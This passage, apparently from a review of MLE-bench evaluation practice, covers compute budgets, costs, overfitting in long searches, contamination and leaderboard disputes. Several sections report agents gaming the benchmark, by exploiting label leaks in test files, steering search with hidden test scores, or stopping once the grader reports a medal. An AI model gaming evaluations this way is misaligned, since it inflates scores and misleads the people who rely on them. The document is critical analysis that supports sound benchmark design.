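| AIRA2 | 8 × 24 | 192 | 71.8 | 57.8 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | 1 × 24 | 24 | 69.6 | 61.1 |
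| MLEvolve | 1 × 12 | 12 | 64.1 | 57.8 |
| MARS | 1 × 24 | 24 | 60.4 | 54.4 |
| AIRA2 | 8 × 3 | 24 | 59.9 | 38.9 |
| AIRA2 | 1 × 24 | 24 | 56.8 | 41.1 |
| PiEvolve | 1 × 24 | 24 | 54.1 | 54.4 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues list MLEvolve among the 24-hour results, but its leaderboard entry gives 12 hours.

AIRA2 has the highest percentile rank when it runs on eight GPUs for a day. With 24 GPU-hours it falls behind Famou-Agent 2.0, MLEvolve and MARS on that measure, and it has the lowest medal rate whether it uses one GPU for a day or eight for three hours. The comparison is somewhat harsh because AIRA2 has a smaller training set, but hardware clearly accounts for much of its lead in the day-long, eight-GPU runs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that AIRA2 isn't designed for compute efficiency and may be a poor choice for short or single-GPU runs.

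CobraAgent, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller Gemini model, reached a percentile rank of 72.7 on one GPU in 24 hours. AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 71.7 with the same number of GPU-hours, using eight GPUs for 3 hours. The refitted formula gives AIRA2 a rank of about 69 on one GPU for 24 hours. AIRA2's 8.8-point lead after 24 hours on eight GPUs is therefore weak evidence about which agent searches better.

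Hambardzumyan and colleagues also argue that working in parallel makes AIRA2 more efficient per GPU-hour, not just faster. At 24 GPU-hours, eight GPUs scored 3.1 percentile points higher than one, but that gap is smaller than the standard error of either score, and the single GPU won slightly more medals. At 144 GPU-hours, the gap was 7.5 points. This is better evidence, but a single GPU takes six days to use 144 GPU-hours, twice the length of the runs the paper describes. The claim is plausible, but the paper needs to explain those longer runs more clearly.

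*ScienceFlow* is a similar case. With up to two GPUs and 24 hours per competition, its agent won medals in 70.2 ± 1.2% of runs on the full benchmark, 4.9 points above the best rival in its comparison. The paper estimates that a limit of one GPU would cut this to 63.6%, below that rival's 65.3%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic because it is based on the GPU settings recorded in the original runs. In new runs, an agent limited to one GPU might have won some of the lost medals another way. The paper also estimates that, with disk space limited to 32 GiB per competition, the medal rate would fall to 59.1% if the agent saved complete copies of its work instead of only the changes.

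Reported running time can also leave out earlier work. *Why Solve It Twice?* reports a 12-hour budget for its agent, half the usual time, on one 48 GB GPU. But that budget probably doesn't include all the computing that went into the skills the agent had stored in earlier phases of its campaign.

### The cost of a sweep

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a default sweep of 1,800 GPU-hours costs about $3,600, and the recommended three sweeps cost about $10,800. Running AIRA2 three times on just 30 competitions, with eight GPUs for 72 hours per attempt, takes 51,840 GPU-hours and costs about $104,000, which few university groups could afford to test a single version of an agent.

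Model use adds a second bill. *RSI Arena* (2026), an evaluation in which people rate models that agents have built, gives recent prices for one inexpensive model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so at those prices one of o1-preview's 2024 sweeps, with 127.5 million input and 15 million output tokens, would cost

$$127.5\times 0.15+15\times 0.60\approx 28$$

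dollars. Input that the provider has already processed and stored costs a tenth as much, which could bring the bill down to about $11. Agents often resend the same material, so the share of stored input can make a large difference. More expensive models and agents that use more tokens can cost over a thousand times as much.

*Praxist* gives such figures for 2026. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, set to its maximum thinking budget, used $38,370 worth of model calls in one sweep, or about $510 per competition. Praxist used $3,054 worth with a DeepSeek model, or about $41 per competition, which the paper presents as roughly a twelfth of the cost. Because the two agents used different models, the figures don't show how much of the saving comes from Praxist's design and how much from DeepSeek's lower prices.

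These figures also leave out the cost of the GPUs. Each agent could run up to eight experiments at a time per competition, each on its own H100 GPU, with a limit of 24 hours for 70 competitions and 36 hours for the other five. That allows up to 14,880 GPU-hours per sweep. If both agents used all of those hours, at $2 an hour, GPU time would add nearly $30,000 to each bill, and Praxist would cost about half as much as Claude Code. If both used far less, the ratio would be closer to the one in the paper.

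Model fees and GPU costs can also be similar. *ResearchGym* (2026), a smaller benchmark based on AI research problems, estimates that a complete run can cost over $300 in model fees and another $360 for an A100 GPU. According to the paper, computing resources beyond 12 GB should make experiments faster without improving scores much. AIRA2's results suggest that this doesn't hold for MLE-bench, where faster experiments let an agent try more programs before time runs out.

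The average cost of past runs can also be a poor predictor of what the next run will cost. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) warns that token use by agents such as AIDE is highly unpredictable, because a single difficult task can lead to many rounds of repairs. A developer who wants to stay within a budget therefore needs a spending limit as well as a time limit.

### How people and agents use extra hours

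People also do better with more time, and early evidence suggested that they gained more from it than agents did. *RE-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark from the research organisation METR, has seven open-ended research engineering tasks, on which 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

The benchmark compares people and agents on the same total time per task, counting the best result from the attempts that fit within it. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead with eight. A likely explanation is that agents can write and run a first solution within minutes, while people need time to understand the problem but then make better use of what they learn.

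The models in this comparison are now far out of date. AIRA2 shows that some agents can keep improving for three days, but it doesn't show whether people would still gain more than agents over that time. Kaggle leaderboards don't show this either, because they record final scores but not the hours each team worked. A new comparison would need experts and current agents to work on the same tasks, with graders scoring both at several points, including some well beyond eight hours.

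### What to report about a budget

Besides the basic settings, Chan and colleagues ask developers to state whether the agent had internet access and whether its prompts contained any Kaggle solutions. For a fair comparison, readers also need the number and type of GPUs per competition, the GPU-hours used, and each model's token count, with cached input listed separately. Developers should also report any computing used to prepare the agent, such as practice on other competitions. *RSI Arena* provides a useful example by reporting each agent's model costs and GPU-hours, how much of its budget it used, and how its GPU jobs ended.

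GPU-hours aren't a standard unit. An hour on an H200 provides far more computing than an hour on the default A10, and the H200's larger memory can hold models that wouldn't fit on the A10. Total cost puts GPUs and model calls on the same scale, but prices change, so developers should also publish how much of each they used.

The purpose of a comparison determines which of these figures need to match. A test of which scaffold searches better should give both agents the same model, hardware and hours. A company choosing an agent would care more about the score for a given amount of money, even if one agent spends it on GPUs and the other on model calls. Scores at several points during the run would help with both purposes, provided the agent chooses its final submission at each point without seeing the test scores.

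## Whether longer searches overfit

A longer run helps only if the agent can tell which of its programs is best. It judges them by validation score, and the highest score becomes less trustworthy as the number of programs grows. Toledo and colleagues found that agents' validation results kept improving over a day while their test results levelled off, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, many of whom worked on the earlier study, later blamed unreliable scoring instead. If they are right, better scoring procedures can fix most of the problem, whereas overfitting would limit long searches even if every score were computed correctly.

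### Luck in the highest score

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs for identifying dog breeds, and each would label 90% of photographs correctly in the long run. Their validation scores will still differ by chance. With about 3,600 photographs, a score typically misses the true accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the truth:

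$$2.51\times 0.5\approx 1.25$$

The agent would therefore expect about 91.25% from a program whose true accuracy is 90%. This error, called selection error, comes entirely from choosing the highest score, since none of the 100 models has memorised a validation photograph.

Selection error grows slowly with the length of the search. The winner's score is 0.77 points too high with 10 programs and 1.62 points too high with 1,000. The size of the validation set matters more. With 400 photographs, the noise is 1.5 points and the best of 100 programs scores about 3.8 points too high. In practice the excess is usually smaller, because similar programs tend to mislabel the same photographs, so their scores are often too high or too low together.

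When all the programs are equally good, choosing the luckiest one does no harm. But suppose their true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest validation score is then about 1.77 points above the average program's, but only half of that lead reflects higher true accuracy. The agent therefore picks a program 0.89 points better than average, when it could have picked one 1.25 points better if it had known the true accuracies. This loss is one effect of the generalization gap, the difference between validation and test performance.

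Even so, a longer search helps in this example. With 1,000 programs, the chosen one would be about 1.15 points better than average. Selection error leads the agent to overestimate the program it chooses and wastes some of its effort. But if all scores are equally noisy, selection error doesn't make the final choice worse as the search goes on, so a decline would need another cause.

### Overfitting and false scores

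One possible cause is true overfitting, in which validation scores shape the programs themselves. An agent keeps each small change that raises the score and builds on it. After hundreds of such steps, its programs may fit quirks of the validation examples and do worse on new ones. In the extreme case, the agent trains its models on the validation examples.

Bugs can cause a decline without any overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether they called it a tie. The agent's program stored the outcomes as names but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. The function found no matches and returned an error of zero, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. If the search selects programs by that score, it will keep this one as its best until the end of the run.

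Longer searches run into more bugs. If one program in 100 has a bug like this, a run of 20 programs has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 200 has an 87% chance. Uneven noise has a similar effect. If some programs compute their scores from very few examples, those scores vary more, and the highest score in a long search will probably be one of them.

Bugs, uneven noise and true overfitting can all make validation scores rise while test scores stall or fall. The two score curves alone can't show which is responsible.

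### What choosing by test score would add

Toledo and colleagues compared four agents on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, giving each run 24 hours and one Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 20 runs per competition with DeepSeek's R1 model and 10 with OpenAI's o3, more than the usual three. They prompted the model to have each program estimate its score by five-fold cross-validation and print the result.

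One agent was AIDE with its original prompts and greedy search, which always works on the program with the best validation score. The other three used the team's own prompts, each with a different search policy. One of them was greedy too. Another kept a population of programs, chose parents in proportion to their scores, edited or combined them, and replaced the weakest. The last used Monte Carlo tree search, which moves down the tree of programs by choosing the child *v* of each program *u* with the highest value of

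$$Q(v)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)+\varepsilon}}$$

*Q* is the average score of a program and its descendants, *N* is the number of times the search has visited the program, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The constant *c* sets the size of the bonus for rarely visited branches.

The team then measured, for the agents running on R1, how much the medal rate would rise if the search could see test scores. Using them throughout, both to guide the search and to choose the submission, had these effects:

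| Agent | Gain in medal rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 9.4 |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 |
| Greedy search | 15.0 |
| AIDE | 16.6 |

The next experiment used validation scores during the search and test scores only to choose the final submission. This raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points according to the paper's conclusion, or 9 to 11.6 according to its detailed results. On 22 competitions, that is two or three more medals. The change accounted for the whole gain in the table for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. Agents had usually written a better program than the one they submitted, and noisy validation scores lowered medal rates mainly by affecting the final choice.

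The experiment is only a diagnostic. Agents may not choose solutions by test score, because the hidden test set stands in for the new data a user would have. If an agent chose that way, there would be no independent measure of how good its choice was.

Even as a diagnostic, picking the program with the highest test score probably overstates the loss, because test scores contain luck too and picking the highest of many selects for it. In the example of 100 equally good programs, choosing by a test score with 0.5 points of noise would appear to gain 1.25 points. This luck could produce medals in contests with small test sets, such as the bird contest with its roughly 64 recordings. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by choosing the program on one half of the test set and grading it on the other.

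Toledo and colleagues also tried submitting the three programs with the highest validation scores and counting only the one with the best test score, which improved performance by about 10%. This method still uses test scores to choose the program, but the gain suggests that good programs were usually near the top of the validation ranking, as one would expect if moderate noise had changed the order of the top programs.

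The evidence for a decline comes mainly from longer runs. The team repeated the experiment with 10 runs per competition and let the agents continue for 90 hours. AIDE levelled off. The agent with tree search improved until about 50 hours and then got worse. The greedy agent reached a medal rate of about 53%, six percentage points above the best 24-hour result, before it also declined. Validation results climbed throughout. In the first day, the team's own prompts had produced a smaller gap between validation and test results than AIDE's, but the gaps became similar over the longer runs.

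### A test with hidden validation labels

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the decline came from the scoring rather than overfitting. They tested this with AIRA2's Hidden Consistent Evaluation protocol, which uses 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for making the final choice. Each part of the protocol removes a different possible source of error.

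| Part of the protocol | Problem it removes |
|---|---|
| One random split, fixed for every program and run | Programs that score well because their validation examples were easy |
| Scoring by separate software | Bugs in the agent's scoring code, misread output and deliberate gaming |
| Validation labels hidden from the agent | Training or tuning on the validation examples |
| Separate data for the final choice | Luck during the search that carries over into the choice of submission |

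The separate software also computes a test score for every program but withholds it from the agents and the search, so researchers can plot test performance afterwards without having influenced the run. The protocol has drawbacks, since people had to prepare the splits for each competition and AIRA2 doesn't retrain its final model on the 20% of the data it held back.

The team ran AIRA2 with and without the protocol on MLE-bench-30, using eight GPUs and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Without the protocol, programs chose their own validation examples and reported their own scores, as in the earlier agents.

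| Measure | Protocol | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank | with | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank | without | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Medal rate (%) | with | 38.9 | 57.8 | 61.1 |
| Medal rate (%) | without | 29.7 | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| Gold medal rate (%) | with | 20.0 | 32.2 | 36.7 |
| Gold medal rate (%) | without | 12.9 | 30.7 | 32.7 |

Between 24 and 72 hours, the percentile rank rose by 4.2 points with the protocol but stalled without it. The version with the protocol ranked 15.0 points higher at 24 hours and 19.7 points higher at 72, though the paper's text gives these differences as 13.0 and 18.4. The standard error of each difference is about 5.5 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

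Under the protocol, AIRA2's test results kept improving even when its submissions were chosen by scores on the same data that guided its search. Overfitting to that data should have made the results worse and worse. Choosing by the untouched 10% instead made little difference. By 24 hours, AIRA2's submissions were about 4 percentile points below the best it could have chosen with test scores, and by 72 hours the gap was slightly smaller. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not memorised data, caused the decline in earlier work.

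### How far the conclusion holds

The experiment gives good evidence that bad scoring hurts AIRA2. The protocol already added 16.5 percentile points after 3 hours, so most of its benefit depends little on the length of the search. At 24 hours the version without it won nearly as many golds, which means much of the loss came from runs that ended far down the leaderboard. If medal-winning runs averaged the 95th percentile in both versions, the remaining runs averaged about the 40th with the protocol and the 24th without it. False perfect scores would produce failures like these, whereas selection error among good programs would more often lower a run by a few places.

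The conclusion about earlier agents is weaker because the protocol hides the validation labels, which removes the easiest way to overfit along with the noise. If the earlier agents had been tuning their programs to visible labels, hiding those labels would also have stopped the decline. The comparison between the two held-out sets doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that AIRA2 did not overfit much to labels it couldn't see.

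Five-fold cross-validation also makes lucky splits a less plausible explanation for Toledo and colleagues' results, because it tests a program on every labelled example once. Bugs and tuning on the validation folds remain plausible explanations.

It's also doubtful that the experiment reproduced the decline. Without the protocol, the percentile rank fell by only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, and the medal and gold rates rose slightly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that performance peaked early and then degraded, but these results show a plateau. In the earlier 90-hour runs, the medal rate did fall from its peak.

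The evidence comes from one system on 30 competitions, with three planned runs for each. Toledo and colleagues recommend at least 10 runs per competition, and preferably 20, because agents' rankings can change with fewer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute. Three days on eight GPUs is a large budget by current standards, but an agent that made many more attempts on the same 10% of the data could still overfit to it.

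### Agents with and without the validation data

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives more direct evidence on label access. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus searched for good models on eight datasets, ranging from census records to image generation, for up to several hundred rounds per dataset. It received validation scores but never saw the validation examples. On all eight datasets, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on a further set of examples that the agent never used.

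The team also checked whether the agent's progress depended on the validation examples. Each time the agent set a new best score, another copy of the model summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to match the result using only that summary and the training data. It came within 5% of the original validation score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short has little room for details about particular validation examples, so the strategies probably didn't depend on them.

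The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. In several tasks they also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen examples, often because the agents had trained on the validation data. Fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation score in all 38 of these cases, but in only 6 of the other 64.

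A standard MLE-bench run falls between these two conditions. As *MARS* notes, an agent without a ready-made validation set has to create one from the labelled data, so it can see the labels. But its task is to get the best result on unseen data, and it gains nothing from a high validation score in itself. The experiments by Bertran and colleagues therefore show that visible labels can lead to severe overfitting, but they don't show that this usually happens in MLE-bench.

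Their validation sets were also much larger than many in MLE-bench, with at least 5,000 examples each. A further experiment shows why size matters. The agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, and it did as well as agents that saw full scores. Because such short answers reveal so little, Bertran and colleagues could prove a limit on overfitting. For an accuracy score on *n* validation examples, the error after the *j*th improvement in *T* attempts is at most

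$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},\qquad N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

*N* is the number of possible sequences of answers up to that improvement, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 50 attempts, the seventh improvement has about 14 million possible sequences. At 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 points with 5,000 examples. It is 11 points with 920 examples, the number of photographs that would guide AIRA2's search in the dog breed contest. With 50 examples it is 47 points, too large to be a useful guarantee. These limits assume the worst case. Bertran and colleagues observed differences of at most 1.9 points.

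### Human entrants on Kaggle

Kaggle entrants also reuse test data, adjusting their models to their public leaderboard scores for weeks. The private leaderboard then shows how much of the improvement was real. According to Bertran and colleagues, a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues compared the two leaderboards in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site, finds that public and private scores generally rise together, though both can vary considerably and some competitions show large differences between them.

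The good record of human entrants on Kaggle is reassuring about AIRA2's protocol, which is very similar to Kaggle's. Entrants can't see the public leaderboard's labels, Kaggle computes the scores, and separate data decide the final ranking. Kaggle also limits the number of uploads and, to some extent, the precision of the scores it shows (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*). An agent that scores its own programs hundreds of times on labels it can see has none of these protections, so we can't infer much about it from the human record.

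The human record also has exceptions. Blum and Hardt cite numerous complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores. They proposed a leaderboard that changes an entrant's best score only when a new model beats it, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a weakness in this design that allows severe overfitting when the dataset is small. Bertran and colleagues adapted the leaderboard idea for their one-word answers.

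Overfitting can also happen during ordinary model tuning, without a leaderboard. Bertran and colleagues cite a large 2025 reanalysis of automatic tuning in which Schneider and colleagues found that overfitting was common but usually mild. In some cases, though, tuning chose settings that did worse on new data than the defaults. An agent may do the same in a competition with little data, even if long searches are safe on average.

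### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would change only whether the agent can see the validation labels. Both versions would use the same agent, one fixed split and outside scoring, and run for at least 72 hours. If test results declined only when the labels were visible, the agent would be overfitting to them. If test results declined in neither version, noise in the earlier scoring would be the better explanation. AIRA2's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed the split, the scoring and the visibility of the labels at once.

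Researchers could learn more by saving every program and scoring it again after the run:

1. Score each program's predictions on its original validation examples with correct code. Any change in the score reveals a bug or misread output.
2. Retrain each program on several new splits. If the leading programs change places, the original ranking depended partly on lucky splits.
3. Score all the programs on a large labelled set that the search never used. Selection error would lower the scores of the programs that had ranked highest. Overfitting would also lower the scores of programs written late in the run, including those that the agent would never have submitted.

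Few competitions have enough data for the last step, but the taxi fare contest could easily spare a million of its 55 million training rows.

A search without feedback would make a useful control. If the agent writes every program from scratch and never sees a score, luck and bugs can still affect the scores, but the scores can't influence later programs. Any additional gap in a normal search of the same length would point to overfitting. AIRA2's reduced version without evolution comes close to this design, since its workers start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones.

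The main experiment would be expensive but feasible. Running two versions 10 times each on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, with 72 hours on one GPU per run, would take 31,680 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $63,000 before model fees, which is less than the assumed GPU cost of running AIRA2 three times on MLE-bench-30.

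## Whether the tasks and the leaderboard are sound

A medal rate can be misleading even when the agent searched carefully and its validation scores were clean. The model's training data may have included the winning solution, the task's files may contain the answers, or the agent may have used the hidden test score to guide its search. Developers may also have tuned the agent to these 75 competitions. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the effect of leaked answers, but the effect of contamination is much harder to measure.

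### What the models may already know

Contamination is a model's exposure during training to a task's data, discussions or winning solutions. Chan and colleagues accept that models may have trained on all public Kaggle material, including the examples in MLE-bench's test sets. In early experiments, they gave GPT-4's base model, the version before its training as an assistant, the first few rows of data from Kaggle's Titanic competition, and it reproduced several more.

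Remembered answers are probably a smaller problem than remembered strategies, because the rules require a separate model to make the predictions. An agent that knows which neural network the winner trained, and how, can write its own code for the same approach. The benchmark's plagiarism checker, Dolos, ignores the names of variables and functions and looks for sequences of 23 code elements that two programs share. It can catch copied code with the names changed, but not newly written code that follows the winner's approach.

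Chan and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-4o in two ways. They first measured how familiar its base model was with a document of *n* tokens, as the average probability it gave to each token *w* after reading the ones before it:

$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The MLE-bench paper measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition as the average probability the model assigned to each token in the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which the winners usually wrote. If knowledge of the solutions had raised its scores, GPT-4o should have done better in familiar competitions, but the paper found no correlation. With 75 competitions, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a weak one. The measure also gives high values to predictable prose that the model has never seen.

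For the second test, they rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every reference to Kaggle and any text an agent didn't need. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.4 ± 1.0% of runs with the new descriptions and 8.5 ± 0.6% with the originals. The 95% range for the difference runs from about −2.2 to +2.4 points, so the test could have missed the loss of a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. A model might still recognise a competition from the column names in the data files, which AIDE shows it and which the rewriting seems to have left unchanged.

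These results are weak evidence about later models. GPT-4o often failed to submit a valid file, and a model that struggles to get any program working gains little from knowing what the winner did, compared with one that can build and debug the winner's design. Someone could repeat the rewriting test with a current agent, using 5,400 GPU-hours (three sweeps), and compare the result with the agent's ordinary score.

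### CobraAgent and the winner of AI4Code

A case from spring 2026 shows what contamination might look like in a strong agent. Dalpha submitted a medal rate of 79.1% for CobraAgent on all 75 competitions, which would put it above Disarray. CobraAgent had won medals in AI4Code, a contest on restoring shuffled text blocks to their places among the code in programming notebooks. BenMyoung opened the submission for Dalpha under the title *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, and in the discussion another user went through 190 AI4Code results from all agents. The best score from any other agent was 0.836, below the 0.853 required for bronze, while CobraAgent scored between 0.855 and 0.861.

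Dalpha then published some of the agent's code, and the same user found six design choices that matched the Kaggle winner's solution, which had been public since November 2022. For example, both fed the whole notebook to the model as one sequence, and both predicted each cell's relative position. The second-placed team had used a very different design. CobraAgent's published code used a newer language model in place of the winner's DeBERTa.

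The user did not accuse Dalpha of wrongdoing and suggested that a language model could have learned the design from public Kaggle material. Dalpha says the agent compared designs in quick experiments on a small part of the data. BenMyoung also says that the agent never searched the web, although it could download pretrained models. Some of the six choices are ones a good engineer would make anyway, such as keeping related notebooks on the same side of the validation split, and a reader who already knows the winning solution will tend to notice matches. Still, six matches with the first-place solution and a score clearly above every other agent's make memory a plausible explanation. The agent's logs might show whether it arrived at the design by reasoning, but Dalpha declined to release them.

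If the model did remember the design, the medal is evidence that it can implement a known solution under a time limit. That skill is useful, but a new problem has no winning solution for the model to remember.

### Files that contain the answers

OpenAI lists known issues in 11 of the 75 competitions, and four of them are label leaks.

| Competition | Source of the leak | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
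| Recognising gestures | label data left in the test files | hidden labels visible |
| Locating smartphones | position logs in the test files | perfect score |
| Kidney tissue | description files for the test images | almost perfect score |
| Requests for free pizza | username of the person who gave the pizza | perfect score |

In September 2025, the developers of one agent noticed a perfect score while reading its logs and found the gesture leak. The test files listed every gesture by name, with its start and end. The agent only had to sort the gestures by start time and translate the names into numbers, without training a model. This breaks the rule that a model must produce the predictions, so checking the logs has a fair chance of catching it.

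The pizza leak is less obvious. A request that names a giver was evidently granted. An agent that trains an ordinary model on every column will use this clue, perhaps without recognising it as a leak, and its code will look normal. OpenAI says the benchmark should drop this competition.

Four of the 75 competitions have known leaks, which can add at most 5.3 percentage points to the medal rate. The pizza contest is the only one of the four in MLE-bench Lite, where its leak can add at most 4.5 points. The actual effect may be smaller, because an agent might have won some of those medals without the leaks, and agents don't always find the leaks. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) reports that the agent Orze won a silver medal in the pizza contest, where a perfect score would have earned gold.

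Some of the other flaws probably lower scores. In *Predicting Molecular Properties*, the test molecules are missing from one of the files that describe molecular structures. A contest on recognising spoken commands has two flaws whose effects may partly cancel out. Its test set contains many more kinds of label than it should, which makes the task harder, but the same speakers appear in the training and test data, which makes it easier.

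OpenAI has left all these flaws in place so that old and new leaderboard entries remain comparable, and it asks teams to include the affected competitions in their scores. It plans to publish the fixes together as version 2, in a different repository, with a column that separates the two versions' results. In spring 2026 its instructions still described version 2 as upcoming. MLE-Bench Revised, the version in the Astra system card, changes far more than these flaws.

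### Steering by the hidden test score

Test-set feedback is any use of the hidden test score during a run to steer the search or choose the submission. It invalidates the score because the agent will keep some programs that did well on the test examples only by chance.

Even a yes-or-no answer helps a great deal. Suppose an agent writes 20 programs, and each has a 10% chance of reaching the bronze threshold on the test data. If the agent picks one without useful information, it wins a medal 10% of the time. If the grader tells it whenever a program has reached a medal, and the programs succeed or fail independently, its chance is

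$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

Programs from the same run resemble one another, so the real gain is smaller. Toledo and colleagues measured gains of 9 to 17 points on MLE-bench Lite when their agents could use test scores throughout the search. Those gains are larger than the gaps between most of the leading agents.

The public argument about this began in February 2026 with LoongFlow, an open-source agent from a team at Baidu. hundredwz (2026) submitted its medal rate of 62.7% in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. AtrixTang pointed out that LoongFlow's code graded every candidate program against the hidden answers and used the scores to decide which ones to develop. AtrixTang argued that such an agent gets more information about the answers the longer it runs, and asked for a separate leaderboard. Another user replied that nobody could check whether agents with private code did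 the same. Joe Needham, who maintains the leaderboard, answered that OpenAI doesn't require source code or full details of the method, and accepted the entry.

OpenAI then added a "Known Leakage" column. According to OpenAI's footnote, an entry gets a mark when its own developers say that the agent uses leaked test labels, so a blank means only that the developers haven't reported this. Two entries, Disarray and LoongFlow, had marks. The mark doesn't distinguish between reading answers in a leaky file and using the test score to guide the agent's search. LoongFlow's mark followed a complaint about its use of the test score.

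Disarray may have received yes-or-no feedback from the hidden test set and used outside data. *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, says it did both, but the article strongly favours Baidu's competing agent. Its evidence is that Disarray had an error of exactly zero on a smartphone satellite-positioning task. Yes-or-no feedback seems unlikely to produce that result, but the task's known leak easily could.

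Disarray led the best unmarked entries of the time by 16.5 points. The four leaks could account for up to 5.3 of these points, and test-set feedback could plausibly account for the rest, judging by the gains that Toledo and colleagues measured. However, those gains came from much weaker agents, and Disarray's code is private, so an outsider can't work out how much of the lead is genuine. Even with test-set feedback, LoongFlow scored only about a point more than the best unmarked entries, but it ran on a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, so this comparison doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

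### The split leaderboard

According to Machine Heart, the maintainers created a separate track on 23 March 2026 for entries without private test feedback. Disarray and LoongFlow moved to a table of additional submissions, and Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro led the main table at 64.4%. The version of the leaderboard with Disarray on top appears to predate this split, since its newest entry is from 14 February.

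Within days, a user complained in the project's repository that the split penalized the teams that had been open about their methods. The user alleged that two agents still on the main leaderboard had also used test scores.

One was Baidu's Famou-Agent. According to the complaint, its published code for a contest on detecting insults graded each program on the hidden labels and ranked it by

$$\text{fitness}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}+m$$

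Here *s* is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower is better, and *m* is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term always lies between 0 and 1, so any program with a medal would outrank any program without one. The Famou-Agent team had said earlier that its feedback came only from a separate validation set, and Machine Heart also reports that the 64.4% involved no private feedback. In the CobraAgent discussion, BenMyoung noted that the code linked from the leaderboard belonged to the first version of Famou-Agent, not the one submitted. The code therefore casts doubt on the original 43.6% but is weaker evidence about version 2.0's 59.6% and 64.4%. According to the complaint, the team emptied its repository in mid-March and had published nothing since that would confirm its account.

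The other agent was Leeroo's, with a medal rate of 50.7%. According to Leeroo's own paper, which the complaint quotes, a run stops once the benchmark's grader reports a medal, so the disagreement is only about whether this matters. It probably does, because once one of the agent's programs has reached a medal, the agent never has to choose between its programs by validation score and can't replace that program with a worse one.

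CobraAgent drew similar questions. To check the format of its files, it ran the benchmark's full grading command, which prints the score and the medal thresholds, instead of the official checker, which does not. BenMyoung replied that the agent received only "valid" or "invalid", and that some runs made five or fewer such calls while others made more than 20. The published part of the tool does discard the grader's output, but it relies on a function that Dalpha has kept private.

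The complaint proposed returning to a single leaderboard, with added columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback. AtrixTang had already opposed such labels, arguing that disclosure doesn't make an invalid score comparable with a valid one. That seems right for a ranking. But a rule that depends on voluntary disclosure rewards teams that don't disclose, and the complaint found complete code for only 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard.

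Much of the difficulty comes from how teams run the benchmark. Each team downloads the competitions, creates the test sets with OpenAI's scripts and does its own grading, so the hidden answers are on its computers. OpenAI could avoid this by running the agents itself, or by giving teams the test inputs and keeping the answers private. The second option would require new test data, because most of the current answers come from public training sets.

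By late April the maintainers had paused submissions, and Dalpha said it would wait for the new criteria. In May, warlockee submitted Orze anyway and stated that the agent had no access to signals from the test set. Orze's claimed 90.9% on MLE-bench Lite leaves out the New York taxi fare contest, where, according to the submission, the grader reversed the score. It also counts a gold in Spaceship Titanic, which isn't one of the 22 Lite competitions. On the official list, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4%.

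### Tuning agents to the same 75 competitions

Developers who run an agent on the benchmark, study its failures and adjust its prompts are carrying out a search of their own, with the medal rate as the score. Suppose a team builds ten versions that would do equally well on new competitions, and any two of them get different results in one competition out of five. If the team keeps the version with the highest medal rate, that rate will on average be too high by about

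$$1.54\times\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{2\times 75}}\approx 0.056$$

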